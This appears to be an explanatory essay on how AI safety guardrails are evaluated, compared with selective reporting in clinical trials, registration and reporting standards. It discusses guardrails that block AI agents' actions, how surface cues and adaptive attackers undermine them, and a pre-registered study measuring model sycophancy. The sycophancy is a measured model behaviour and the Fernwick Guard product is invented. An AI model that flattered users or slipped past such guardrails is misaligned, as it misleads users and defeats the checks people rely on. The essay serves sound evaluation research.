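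Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, went further and relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets to create a test called GuardZoo. Three AI models labelled each item independently. They agreed on both the verdict and the categories of harm for 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. That 38% can include items that all three models called unsafe but categorised differently, so it is not an error rate. Given the Munich group's findings, the labels the models agreed on could also be wrong, although these three models are newer and more general than the judges in that study.

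GuardZoo also shows how much a score can depend on whether a guardrail has learned the test's definitions. As released, eight guardrails from Meta, Alibaba and Google had accuracies between 45% and 77%. After Mo and colleagues trained them on GuardZoo's labels, all eight scored between 87% and 89% on other items from the same sources. The training nearly erased the differences between the products, but it did not make them equally good at recognising harm elsewhere. On two datasets not used in training, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 81% and its F1 only 37.

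Relabelling cannot settle cases where informed people disagree. Yang and colleagues gave the answers in such cases a third label, "disputed". None of the seven judges and guardrails they tested on disguised requests had both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate.

### Surface cues

A guardrail can also score well on a correctly labelled test by recognising some incidental feature that the unsafe items share. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such features in tests of guardrails that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Both work at Kontext, whose web address ends in ".security".

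They first tried crude rules that required no understanding of the steps. In one collection of 1,220 agent steps, a rule that gave every use of a tool that tool's most common label had an F1 of 0.901. When they tested it on a subject area they had kept out of its data, F1 fell to 0.495. In another collection, where most steps were unsafe, calling every step unsafe gave an F1 of 0.836.

The second collection also shows that a score can depend on whether steps or tasks are counted equally, and either choice is defensible. The collection's harmful tasks averaged 7.3 steps and its harmless ones 1.7, so harmful tasks dominated any count by step. The guardrail TS-Guard had an F1 of 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every task did. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and safe items, barely changed.

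A guardrail may not use a cue that predicts the labels. To check, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guardrail on 64 steps, changing only the cue. When they reworded a tag around text from outside sources, Haiku's accuracy rose from 73% to 82%. When they replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes, it fell to 62%. Haiku blocked every unsafe step throughout, so only false alarms changed its accuracy. Changing only the layout of the data had a much smaller effect.

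The same edits hardly affected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and rewording the tag changed only three of 64 decisions by a compressed copy of TS-Guard. Haiku's reaction was partly reasonable, since the new tag made it clearer that the text came from outside, and the codes removed information about what the tools did. But a customer's tools and tags will differ from those in the test, and for a guardrail as sensitive as Haiku, that difference alone could change the false-alarm rate by more than the gap between competing products.

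## What clinical trials revealed about selective reporting

The evidence on guardrails so far doesn't show how many poor results their makers measured but never published. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and researchers found a way to measure it. Trials on people require approval, so for most trials an ethics committee or regulator has a dated plan on file. Researchers with access to those files can compare the plan with the published article.

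Researchers call this plan a protocol. It lists the outcomes they will measure and usually names one as the primary outcome, which they use to judge whether the treatment worked. They have to choose it in advance because trials measure many outcomes and, as with a large pool of test sets, one will often look like a success by chance. In outcome switching, a researcher picks the primary outcome after seeing the results, and so can report that one.

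### Protocols compared with articles

In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) were the first to compare protocols with journal articles for a representative group of published trials. They searched the files of two Danish ethics committees for 1994 and 1995 and found protocols for 274 randomised trials. By 2003, 102 of these had led to journal articles. Those 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total, with a median of 27 per trial.

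In 51 (62%) of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one. Researchers in one trial had planned to measure how many patients survived without a further event, but left that result out of their articles. None of the articles mentioned that a primary outcome had changed.

Statistically significant results were also more likely to be reported in full. For measures of benefit, the odds were 2.4 times as high, as they would be if, for example, articles gave full data for 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high. Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left anything out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. Guardrail makers' answers about unpublished tests would probably be no more reliable.

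The 62% figure measures departures from the plan, which are not always attempts to make results look better. Of the 51 trials that departed from their plans, 16 had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Some protocols were vague, and a planned measurement can turn out to be impractical. The figure is also higher than in a 2015 review of 27 such comparisons, which found that a median of 31% of trials had a changed primary outcome. Eight of the 27 examined the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in about half the trials.

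Commercial motives do not explain all selective reporting. Chan and colleagues found no link between the size of the bias and who had paid for the trial. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a group of 48 government-funded trials, 42 of which left out at least one measure of benefit. Academic papers about guardrails therefore deserve the same scrutiny as a company's product page.

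### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It sets the methods in advance and later submits the results, including the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The FDA therefore has the results of failed trials even when the company doesn't publish them in a journal.

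Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They looked for an article on each trial and wrote to the company if they could not find one. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the researchers assumed readers would treat the first comparison with placebo in the results as the main finding.

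| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and reported 94% of them as positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials to be positive. Eleven trials that the FDA considered questionable or negative were published as positive. In each of them, the planned primary outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

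Selective reporting also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured the effect of each drug as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the way the articles presented the published trials accounts for roughly 0.04. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real effect.

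The exaggeration varied from drug to drug, which distorted comparisons between them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 0% of fluoxetine (Prozac) trials and 60% of sertraline (Zoloft) trials had unpublished results. Both drugs have an effect size of 0.26 in the FDA's data. In the journals, fluoxetine's is 0.29 and sertraline's is 0.42. Escitalopram (Lexapro) has a larger effect than sertraline in the FDA's data (0.31 to 0.26) and a smaller one in the journals (0.36 to 0.42). The gaps in the FDA's data are small enough to be chance, but the journals would have misled a doctor about which drug had the better evidence. A guardrail buyer who compares one maker's full results with another's selected ones faces the same risk.

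Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had rejected them. Other evidence points to the researchers and their sponsors. In two groups of studies covered by *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, 97% to 99% of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal.

In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published openly as failures, compared with about one in ten such trials of the older drugs. Six were never published. The last two were published only in a combined article, which reached a significant result by handling dropouts differently than planned.

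The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Those doses are the ones that did well in trials, however, so the narrower count leaves out some of the failures. New registration rules probably contributed to the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have too.

### Checking trials as they appeared

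These comparisons came years after the trials, too late to correct the articles while doctors were first reading them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared each trial's reported outcomes with its protocol if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with its entry in a public registry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that asks authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team counted a declared change as correct reporting. For every trial that broke the guideline, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

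| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a letter | Letters published | Primary outcomes correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 18 of 22 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 24 of 34 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | 27 of 28 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 | 74 of 97 |

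A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to need a letter, so the total of 58 out of 67 trials (87%) sounds worse than it is. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported nearly all primary outcomes but fewer than half of secondary ones. Across the five journals, articles correctly reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the misreporting changed any trial's conclusion.

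The editors' replies help explain why the practice persisted. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Both it and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although the articles added outcomes that had not been planned. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also argued that interested readers could compare article and protocol for themselves, a comparison that took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

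Editors at *Annals* objected that planned methods can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT allows such changes if authors disclose them. The editors' complaint that registry entries are often vague is stronger. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, which left no single plan to check the article against.

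The team knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it recorded. The *New England Journal of Medicine* gave journalists a list of supposed errors in the team's work on one trial, but in one item the journal's editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

### Who pays for the test

Andreas Lundh led a review for Cochrane, an organisation that prepares systematic reviews of medical evidence, on whether industry-funded trials produce different results. The 2017 version combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Its results were much the same as those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version, covering 48 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies more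 often reported that the product worked, less often found harms, and more often drew conclusions in the product's favour.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The most-cited trials probably report favourable results more often than the average trial, so neither figure applies to industry trials in general. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results were favourable in 90% of the trials that published it and 84% of the rest.

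A high success rate does not by itself show selective reporting. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed, or it may compare the drug with a weak rival. The antidepressant studies are better evidence because they check what journals published against the FDA's records of the same trials.

Sponsors also have many chances to influence a trial before anyone writes the article. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet*. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without the involvement of the sponsor or a firm that runs trials under contract. Guardrail makers, who usually run their own tests, have even more control.

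### Diagnostic tests are a closer match

A guardrail is more like a blood test than a drug. Both sort cases into positive and negative, and testers compare the results with a separate verdict that they assume is correct. Doctors call this verdict the reference standard, and for a guardrail it is the label on the prompt. Sensitivity, the share of sick people the test detects, corresponds to recall. Specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is one minus the false-positive rate.

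Leeflang (2008), in *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns that "test accuracy is not a fixed property of a test". It varies with the patients, how ill they are and where the testing takes place. The easiest way to get a flattering result is to compare people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly healthy. Such a study leaves out the doubtful cases, which are the ones doctors usually need a test for.

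Researchers have measured the effect with the diagnostic odds ratio. For recall R and false-positive rate F, this is

[R / (1 − R)] / [F / (1 − F)].

Across 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, those that compared patients with a separate healthy group gave odds ratios three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as those that used ordinary clinic patients. A test with a true recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an odds ratio of 36. If the odds ratio tripled to 108 and the false-positive rate stayed at 10%, the recall would appear to be 92%.

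The size of the effect is uncertain and depends on the test. Among 487 other evaluations, the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies of severe cases and healthy people, but only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies that included healthy people or others not suspected of having the disease hardly changed the results, but with five studies left, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

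Guardrail tests can have the same weakness. Qwen3Guard's 8B model flagged no harmless prompts in a test without borderline cases, while its 4B model, in a different test, flagged 82% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. The comparison is rough because the models differ. Ordinary traffic presumably contains both kinds of prompt, so a buyer needs to know how many borderline prompts a test contained before applying its error rates to customers.

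*The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* shows how common such faults can be in one field. Of 75 studies of blood tests for Lyme disease, 57 compared known patients with a separate control group, which leaves out everyone who is hard to diagnose. The most common fault was using blood-test results to help decide who had the disease, so that the test under study was partly checked against its own results. Something similar can happen when AI models label the prompts used to test a guardrail. For example, an Alibaba model helped label the test that Wu and colleagues gave to Alibaba's guardrail.

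Many of the Lyme studies also chose the cut-off between positive and negative after seeing the results. According to a chapter on this practice in Leeflang's thesis, if a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, a study of 40 people that picks the best cut-off afterwards will report about 90% for each, and a study of 200 about 86%. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples from a large set of real answers to a depression questionnaire, and also found that the bias shrank as samples grew. Choosing the cut-off afterwards overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Guardrail tests often use more than 1,000 prompts, so choosing a single threshold this way should add only a modest bias.

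### How far the comparison holds

A guardrail maker gains from a high score much as a drug company gains from a successful trial, and academics in both fields gain from results that look like progress. Guardrail testing also leaves more room for choice than clinical trials do. A typical trial of a newer antidepressant needed about 440 patients, whereas a guardrail maker can run the product on another set of prompts the same afternoon. Seven test sets, two modes and four metrics already give 56 possible headline figures, and readers have no protocol to check for which of them the maker meant to report.

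It would still be wrong to apply the 32% figure for antidepressants to guardrails. That figure exists only because the FDA held a nearly complete set of results. Nobody needs permission to test a guardrail, so no committee receives a test plan and no regulator holds a file of results. An independent re-test can show that a product does worse than its maker reported, but not whether the maker already knew. The closest parallel in AI is Chatbot Arena, where models were tested on an outside platform and researchers could count the private versions.

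Unlike treatments for depression, guardrails face attackers who adapt. People who want to get past a guardrail can study it and rewrite their prompts, so even a complete and honest figure may be too high a few months later. A low score in a later re-test could therefore reflect new attacks, selective reporting or both. Publishing test prompts is also riskier than publishing a trial protocol, because the prompts can help attackers and makers may train their next model on them.

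Guardrails also change far faster than drugs. Fluoxetine is the same molecule as in 1987, so the trials in its FDA file still apply to the drug patients take, and researchers can pool evidence gathered over many years. Evidence about guardrails goes out of date with each release, so a test result without a version number and a date is of little use to a buyer. Llama Guard's recall on legal examples, for instance, changed sharply from one version to the next.

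Outsiders can check a published figure for an open guardrail much more easily than doctors can check a drug trial. Repeating an antidepressant trial takes hundreds of patients, while anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the guardrail on the same prompts at the same threshold. Checking a commercial service often requires the maker's cooperation, which Palit and Woods could not always get.

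## What trial registration and reporting rules changed

Since the 1990s, governments, medical journals and researchers have introduced rules against selective reporting in clinical trials. Some rules require researchers to register their plans publicly, and others list what a protocol or article must contain. Positive results became much rarer where researchers had to commit to a plan in advance, although other changes may explain part of the fall. Many sponsors have ignored their legal duty to post results.

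### Registries, protocols and checklists

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers enter a trial's plan, including its primary outcome. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law now requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register each trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the law does not cover most of them.

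A trial's registry entry is short, and the full plan is in the protocol. SPIRIT, a standard for what protocols should contain, dates from 2013 and was last revised in 2025 (Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025), *SPIRIT 2025 statement*). A vague protocol is of little use as a check. If it names only "depression" as the outcome, the researchers can later choose between the average score and the share of patients who recovered, and measure either one after six weeks or after eight. That gives them four chances of success.

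CONSORT, the guideline behind COMPare's letters to the journals, is the matching checklist for articles on randomised trials. It first appeared in 1996, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) revised it to 30 items. Authors should now state how and when they measured each planned outcome and how they summarised it. They should also explain why they added any unplanned outcome or analysis. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality, since researchers can report a badly designed trial completely.

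STARD is the equivalent reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy. CONSORT, SPIRIT and STARD now all have versions for AI. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published CONSORT-AI in 2020 alongside SPIRIT-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They added or changed 18 items after consulting more than 240 people.

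| Tool | What it covers | What it can prevent or expose | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Plan and summary results | Hidden trials, switched primary outcomes | Vague entries, or missing results if nobody enforces the rules |
| SPIRIT, SPIRIT-AI | Protocol | Plans loose enough to fit several outcomes | Researchers departing from the plan |
| CONSORT, CONSORT-AI | Article on a randomised trial | Undeclared changes, missing patients | Trials that never lead to an article |
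| STARD, STARD-AI | Article on a test's accuracy | Unexplained choice of cases, cut-offs chosen afterwards | Weak study designs, unpublished studies |

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publishing them.

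Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some measure of heart disease other than their primary outcome. If researchers had not had to declare a primary outcome and could have presented that other measure as the main result, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, about the same share as before 2000. The exact number depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are among the twelve.

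However, other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot show that registration caused the fall. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), so the fall is unlikely to have come from a shift to the harder test of comparing treatments with other drugs. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied, so the growing scarcity of new heart drugs is also an unlikely explanation. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, and Kaplan and Irvin take more seriously the possibility that this left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers outside it had initiated most of the earlier ones.

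The trials' primary outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. The rest counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, which are harder to influence. But this shift explains little of the drop in successes, because successes also fell among the trials that counted events, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

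Larger trials may also produce fewer positive results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. A low success rate is therefore normal for such trials, though 8% is lower still.

Deaths from any cause provide a partial check on outcome switching, because death is hard to redefine. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported total deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. Outcome switching cannot easily explain that difference, so the treatments themselves may have been less effective in the later period. But the numbers are small, and six of the earlier articles did not report total deaths, which may have made the earlier results look better than they were.

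The timing of registration also weakens the comparison, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their teams registered them before publication but after the work had begun, and some could have seen early data by then. Registration probably caused part of the fall in positive results, though this comparison can't show how much. Twelve trials had other significant findings that, without registration, their teams could have presented as the main result.

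### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a registered report, in which the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results are known. Reviewers later check that the authors followed the plan, and editors may not reject the article because of its results (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). Unlike registration alone, this removes the main reward for a positive result.

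Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Nobody assigned studies to the two formats at random, so part of the gap may come from who uses them. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt an idea or want to repeat someone else's surprising experiment, and such studies would more often fail to support their hypothesis in any format. Scheel and colleagues say only that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor.

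The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Suppose that every hypothesis in the ordinary articles was true and that every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Only 90% of the studies would then have positive results. If half the hypotheses were true, and 5% of the false ones passed by chance, the share would be

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%,

which is close to the figure for registered reports. Authors could reach 96% honestly only by testing almost nothing but true hypotheses with very powerful studies.

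### The legal duty to post results

Registration shows that a trial exists, but doctors also need its results. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) made the first full check of whether sponsors obeyed the US law requiring them to report results after the government clarified it. In September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and late for another 23%, and had posted none for the remaining 1,523. The on-time share had not risen since July 2018.

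After adjustment for other differences, the odds of posting results on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, so commercial secrecy was not the main obstacle. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31%. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that staff and routine matter a great deal. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

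The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, so a sponsor one year late on one trial could owe over $3.6 million. DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had acted, and thought this was a likely reason for the poor compliance. The FDA has since begun sending warnings. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026.

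The earlier *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015) found that sponsors had posted results within a year for only 13% of trials. That study included some trials that the law did not cover, so the rise from 13% to 41% overstates the improvement.

Many trials in Europe have also failed to report results on time. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018) found that half of the trials due to report results on the older European register had missed their deadline. It also found so many errors in the register that even regulators might have struggled to tell who was complying. A stricter law came into force in 2022. Of the first 234 drug trials due to report under it, 116 posted results on time, 20 posted them late and 98 did not post substantive results, according to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe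 violate new transparency law* (2026).

The European Medicines Agency responded within months. Every quarter, it now publishes the share of due trials with missing results, and sponsors get automatic reminders before and after each deadline. The missing share is below 10% in its latest figures, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). Some of the drop from 42% may be due to a difference in counting. The earlier study looked for substantive results, while regulators do not appear to check what the uploaded documents contain, and some documents have lacked basic outcome data. Outsiders also cannot see which sponsors have received extensions. An independent dashboard built from the same register gives a different compliance rate.

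### Whether authors follow the checklists

Trial reports are more complete in journals that endorse the CONSORT checklist. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which reporting was better in endorsing journals for 25 of 27 checklist items. These journals may also have stricter editors or more careful authors, so the checklist may not be the cause of the difference.

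Reports of AI product trials meet most reporting requirements but often miss the ones that matter most. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 trials. The median article satisfied 90% of the checklist, but only 20% of articles met the item on the algorithm version tested, 42% the item on access to the product or its code, and 31% the item on access to the protocol. Only ten of the 65 articles said they had used CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals required or recommended it.

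Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found much the same gaps in 74 newer articles, nearly all on language models. Seventeen (23%) fully reported the version of the AI system, and none fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality or missing inputs. Articles that cited CONSORT-AI reported some items better but still had the main technical gaps.

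These percentages depend on how strictly the reviewers marked. On the item about how researchers fitted the AI product into the clinic, Martindale and colleagues passed 98% of articles and Ko and colleagues 28%. Ko and colleagues split each item into several questions and passed an article only if it addressed all of them, while Martindale and colleagues counted an item as satisfied when it did not apply. The trials they reviewed also differed. Some items fit generative AI badly, and CONSORT-AI has no item for a language model's standing instructions or settings, although either can change the results.

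Filling in a checklist does not guarantee disclosure either. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, as completed for one study that analysed sound recordings, gives a location in the article for most items but has nine blank entries. Six of these make up the closing section, which covers registration, the protocol, funding, commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether others can audit the outputs. Some of this information may appear elsewhere, but a reader who relied on the checklist would not find it.

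### A disclosure list for guardrails

STARD-AI can be applied to guardrails with few changes because a guardrail test closely resembles a diagnostic one. The checklist has 40 numbered items, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) notes that its length may put people off. The table shortens the checklist to ten disclosures and fills them in for an invented product, Fernwick Guard.

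| Disclosure | STARD-AI items | Entry for Fernwick Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and policy | 3 | Screens customers' messages to a bank's chatbot. Blocks attempts to manipulate the chatbot and requests for help with fraud, as defined in policy 4. Does not screen documents or the chatbot's answers. |
| Version and settings | 13, 15a | Version 3.1, cloud service, English, maker's standard instructions. |
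| Source and sampling of items | 7–11 | A random sample of two banks' messages from January 2026, and attacks that an outside firm wrote in February. |
| Who labelled the items, and how | 12, 16a, 17b | Two fraud specialists applied policy 4 to all 6,000 messages without seeing the guardrail's verdicts. They disagreed on 240, and a third specialist decided. |
| Threshold, and when the maker fixed it | 15c | 0.62, fixed on 3 March 2026 using separate data. The test took place on 16 March. |
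| Full table of hits and misses | 30 | Of 1,000 harmful messages: 872 flagged, 118 passed, 10 without a verdict. Of 5,000 harmless messages: 60 flagged, 4,915 passed, 25 without a verdict. |
| Missing or refused verdicts | 19, 20 | 35 time-outs. The product lets a message through after a time-out, so all 35 count as passes. |
| Uncertainty | 31 | Recall 87.2% (95% confidence interval 85.0% to 89.1%). False-positive rate 1.2% (0.9% to 1.5%). |
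| Funding | 38, 39 | The maker paid for the test, and its employees ran it. |
| Registration number | 36, 37 | Plan FG-0316 (invented), public since 9 March 2026. One unplanned analysis: recall by type of attack. |

With these entries, a buyer can recalculate every figure and see, for example, how the handling of time-outs affects the results. If the maker had dropped the time-outs, recall would have risen to 88.1%. If the bank sets its system to block messages after a time-out, recall becomes 88.2%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1.2% to 1.7%.

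A buyer can also adjust the figures to its own traffic. One STARD-AI question is whether the test contains cases in the proportion that users would encounter. This test does not, since one message in six is harmful. On the test, 94% of flagged messages are harmful. If only one message in 500 is harmful at the bank, then with the same recall and false-positive rate, 13% of flagged messages would be harmful.

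Two more STARD-AI items would be worth adding for products that face many borderline requests. Under these items, a study reports how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and what other conditions the remaining patients had. For a guardrail, the equivalents are the share of attacks that are blatant and the share of harmless messages that resemble attacks. Fernwick Guard's random sample of bank messages probably contains few such harmless messages, so its 1.2% is weak evidence of how it would treat a customer who asks how card fraud works.

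A maker could run ten tests of an AI safety product, fill in the whole reporting list truthfully for the one with the best result, and not mention the others. A reader could discover this only by checking the registration number, one of the list's ten entries, and only if the maker had to register every test before running it and post every result.

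## Pre-registration and reporting standards in AI evaluation

Nobody has to register a test of an AI system, and few researchers do. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls pre-registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pre-registered comparison of guardrails. The closest study is Gringras's own, which tested AI models rather than guardrails. Other researchers have proposed ways to adapt pre-registration to AI, and one group has built a tool that checks what published evaluations disclose.

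### A registered study of six models

Gringras, a physician at Harvard, studied whether a safety score measured on an AI model alone still holds when the model runs inside a scaffold, software that sends the model several prompts and combines its answers. Before collecting data, Gringras posted the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public site for dated research plans.

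Six models then answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Multi-agent used a second copy of the model to criticise the first answer. Map-reduce split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. The questions came from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers (2,000) came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

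A fixed rule graded about four fifths of the answers by which option the model had chosen. An AI judge graded the rest, after software had removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them. This blinding could only affect the judged fifth, since a fixed rule grades the same answer the same way whatever produced it.

The plan also set a margin of equivalence of 2 percentage points either way, which Gringras chose as the smallest change that might plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Two conditions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within this margin. ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.2. This drop is statistically significant but too small to matter by the study's standard. The multi-agent scaffold gave nearly the same result, while map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

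Without a margin fixed in advance, a researcher could describe the same 0.8-point difference as a significant loss of safety or as no meaningful change. Similarly, a guardrail maker could call a one-point lead a win and a one-point deficit a tie.

The averages hid large differences. Only four of the 12 single-benchmark comparisons between a scaffold and direct use met the 2-point standard. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

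### When the plan was wrong

The sycophancy questions in the original plan turned out not to measure sycophancy. They asked models for facts about AI, such as whether they use self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras filed an addendum to the plan, replaced these questions with 500 in which the user expresses an opinion, and kept the old ones to check whether scaffolds disturb ordinary recall.

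With the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 10.8 points higher on the old questions and 16.8 points lower on the new ones. With the wrong label, the paper would have reported that the scaffold made Opus less sycophantic.

An addendum carries less weight than an original plan, and here data collection had already begun with the old questions. Of Gringras's four specific predictions about individual benchmarks, only the prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy held. The evidence for it is a gain of 2.1 points on the replacement questions. The paper discloses the change, so a sceptical reader can discount that result.

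Gringras also lists the other departures from the plan. The study eventually followed the plan on four of the nine points listed, and the table shows the other five.

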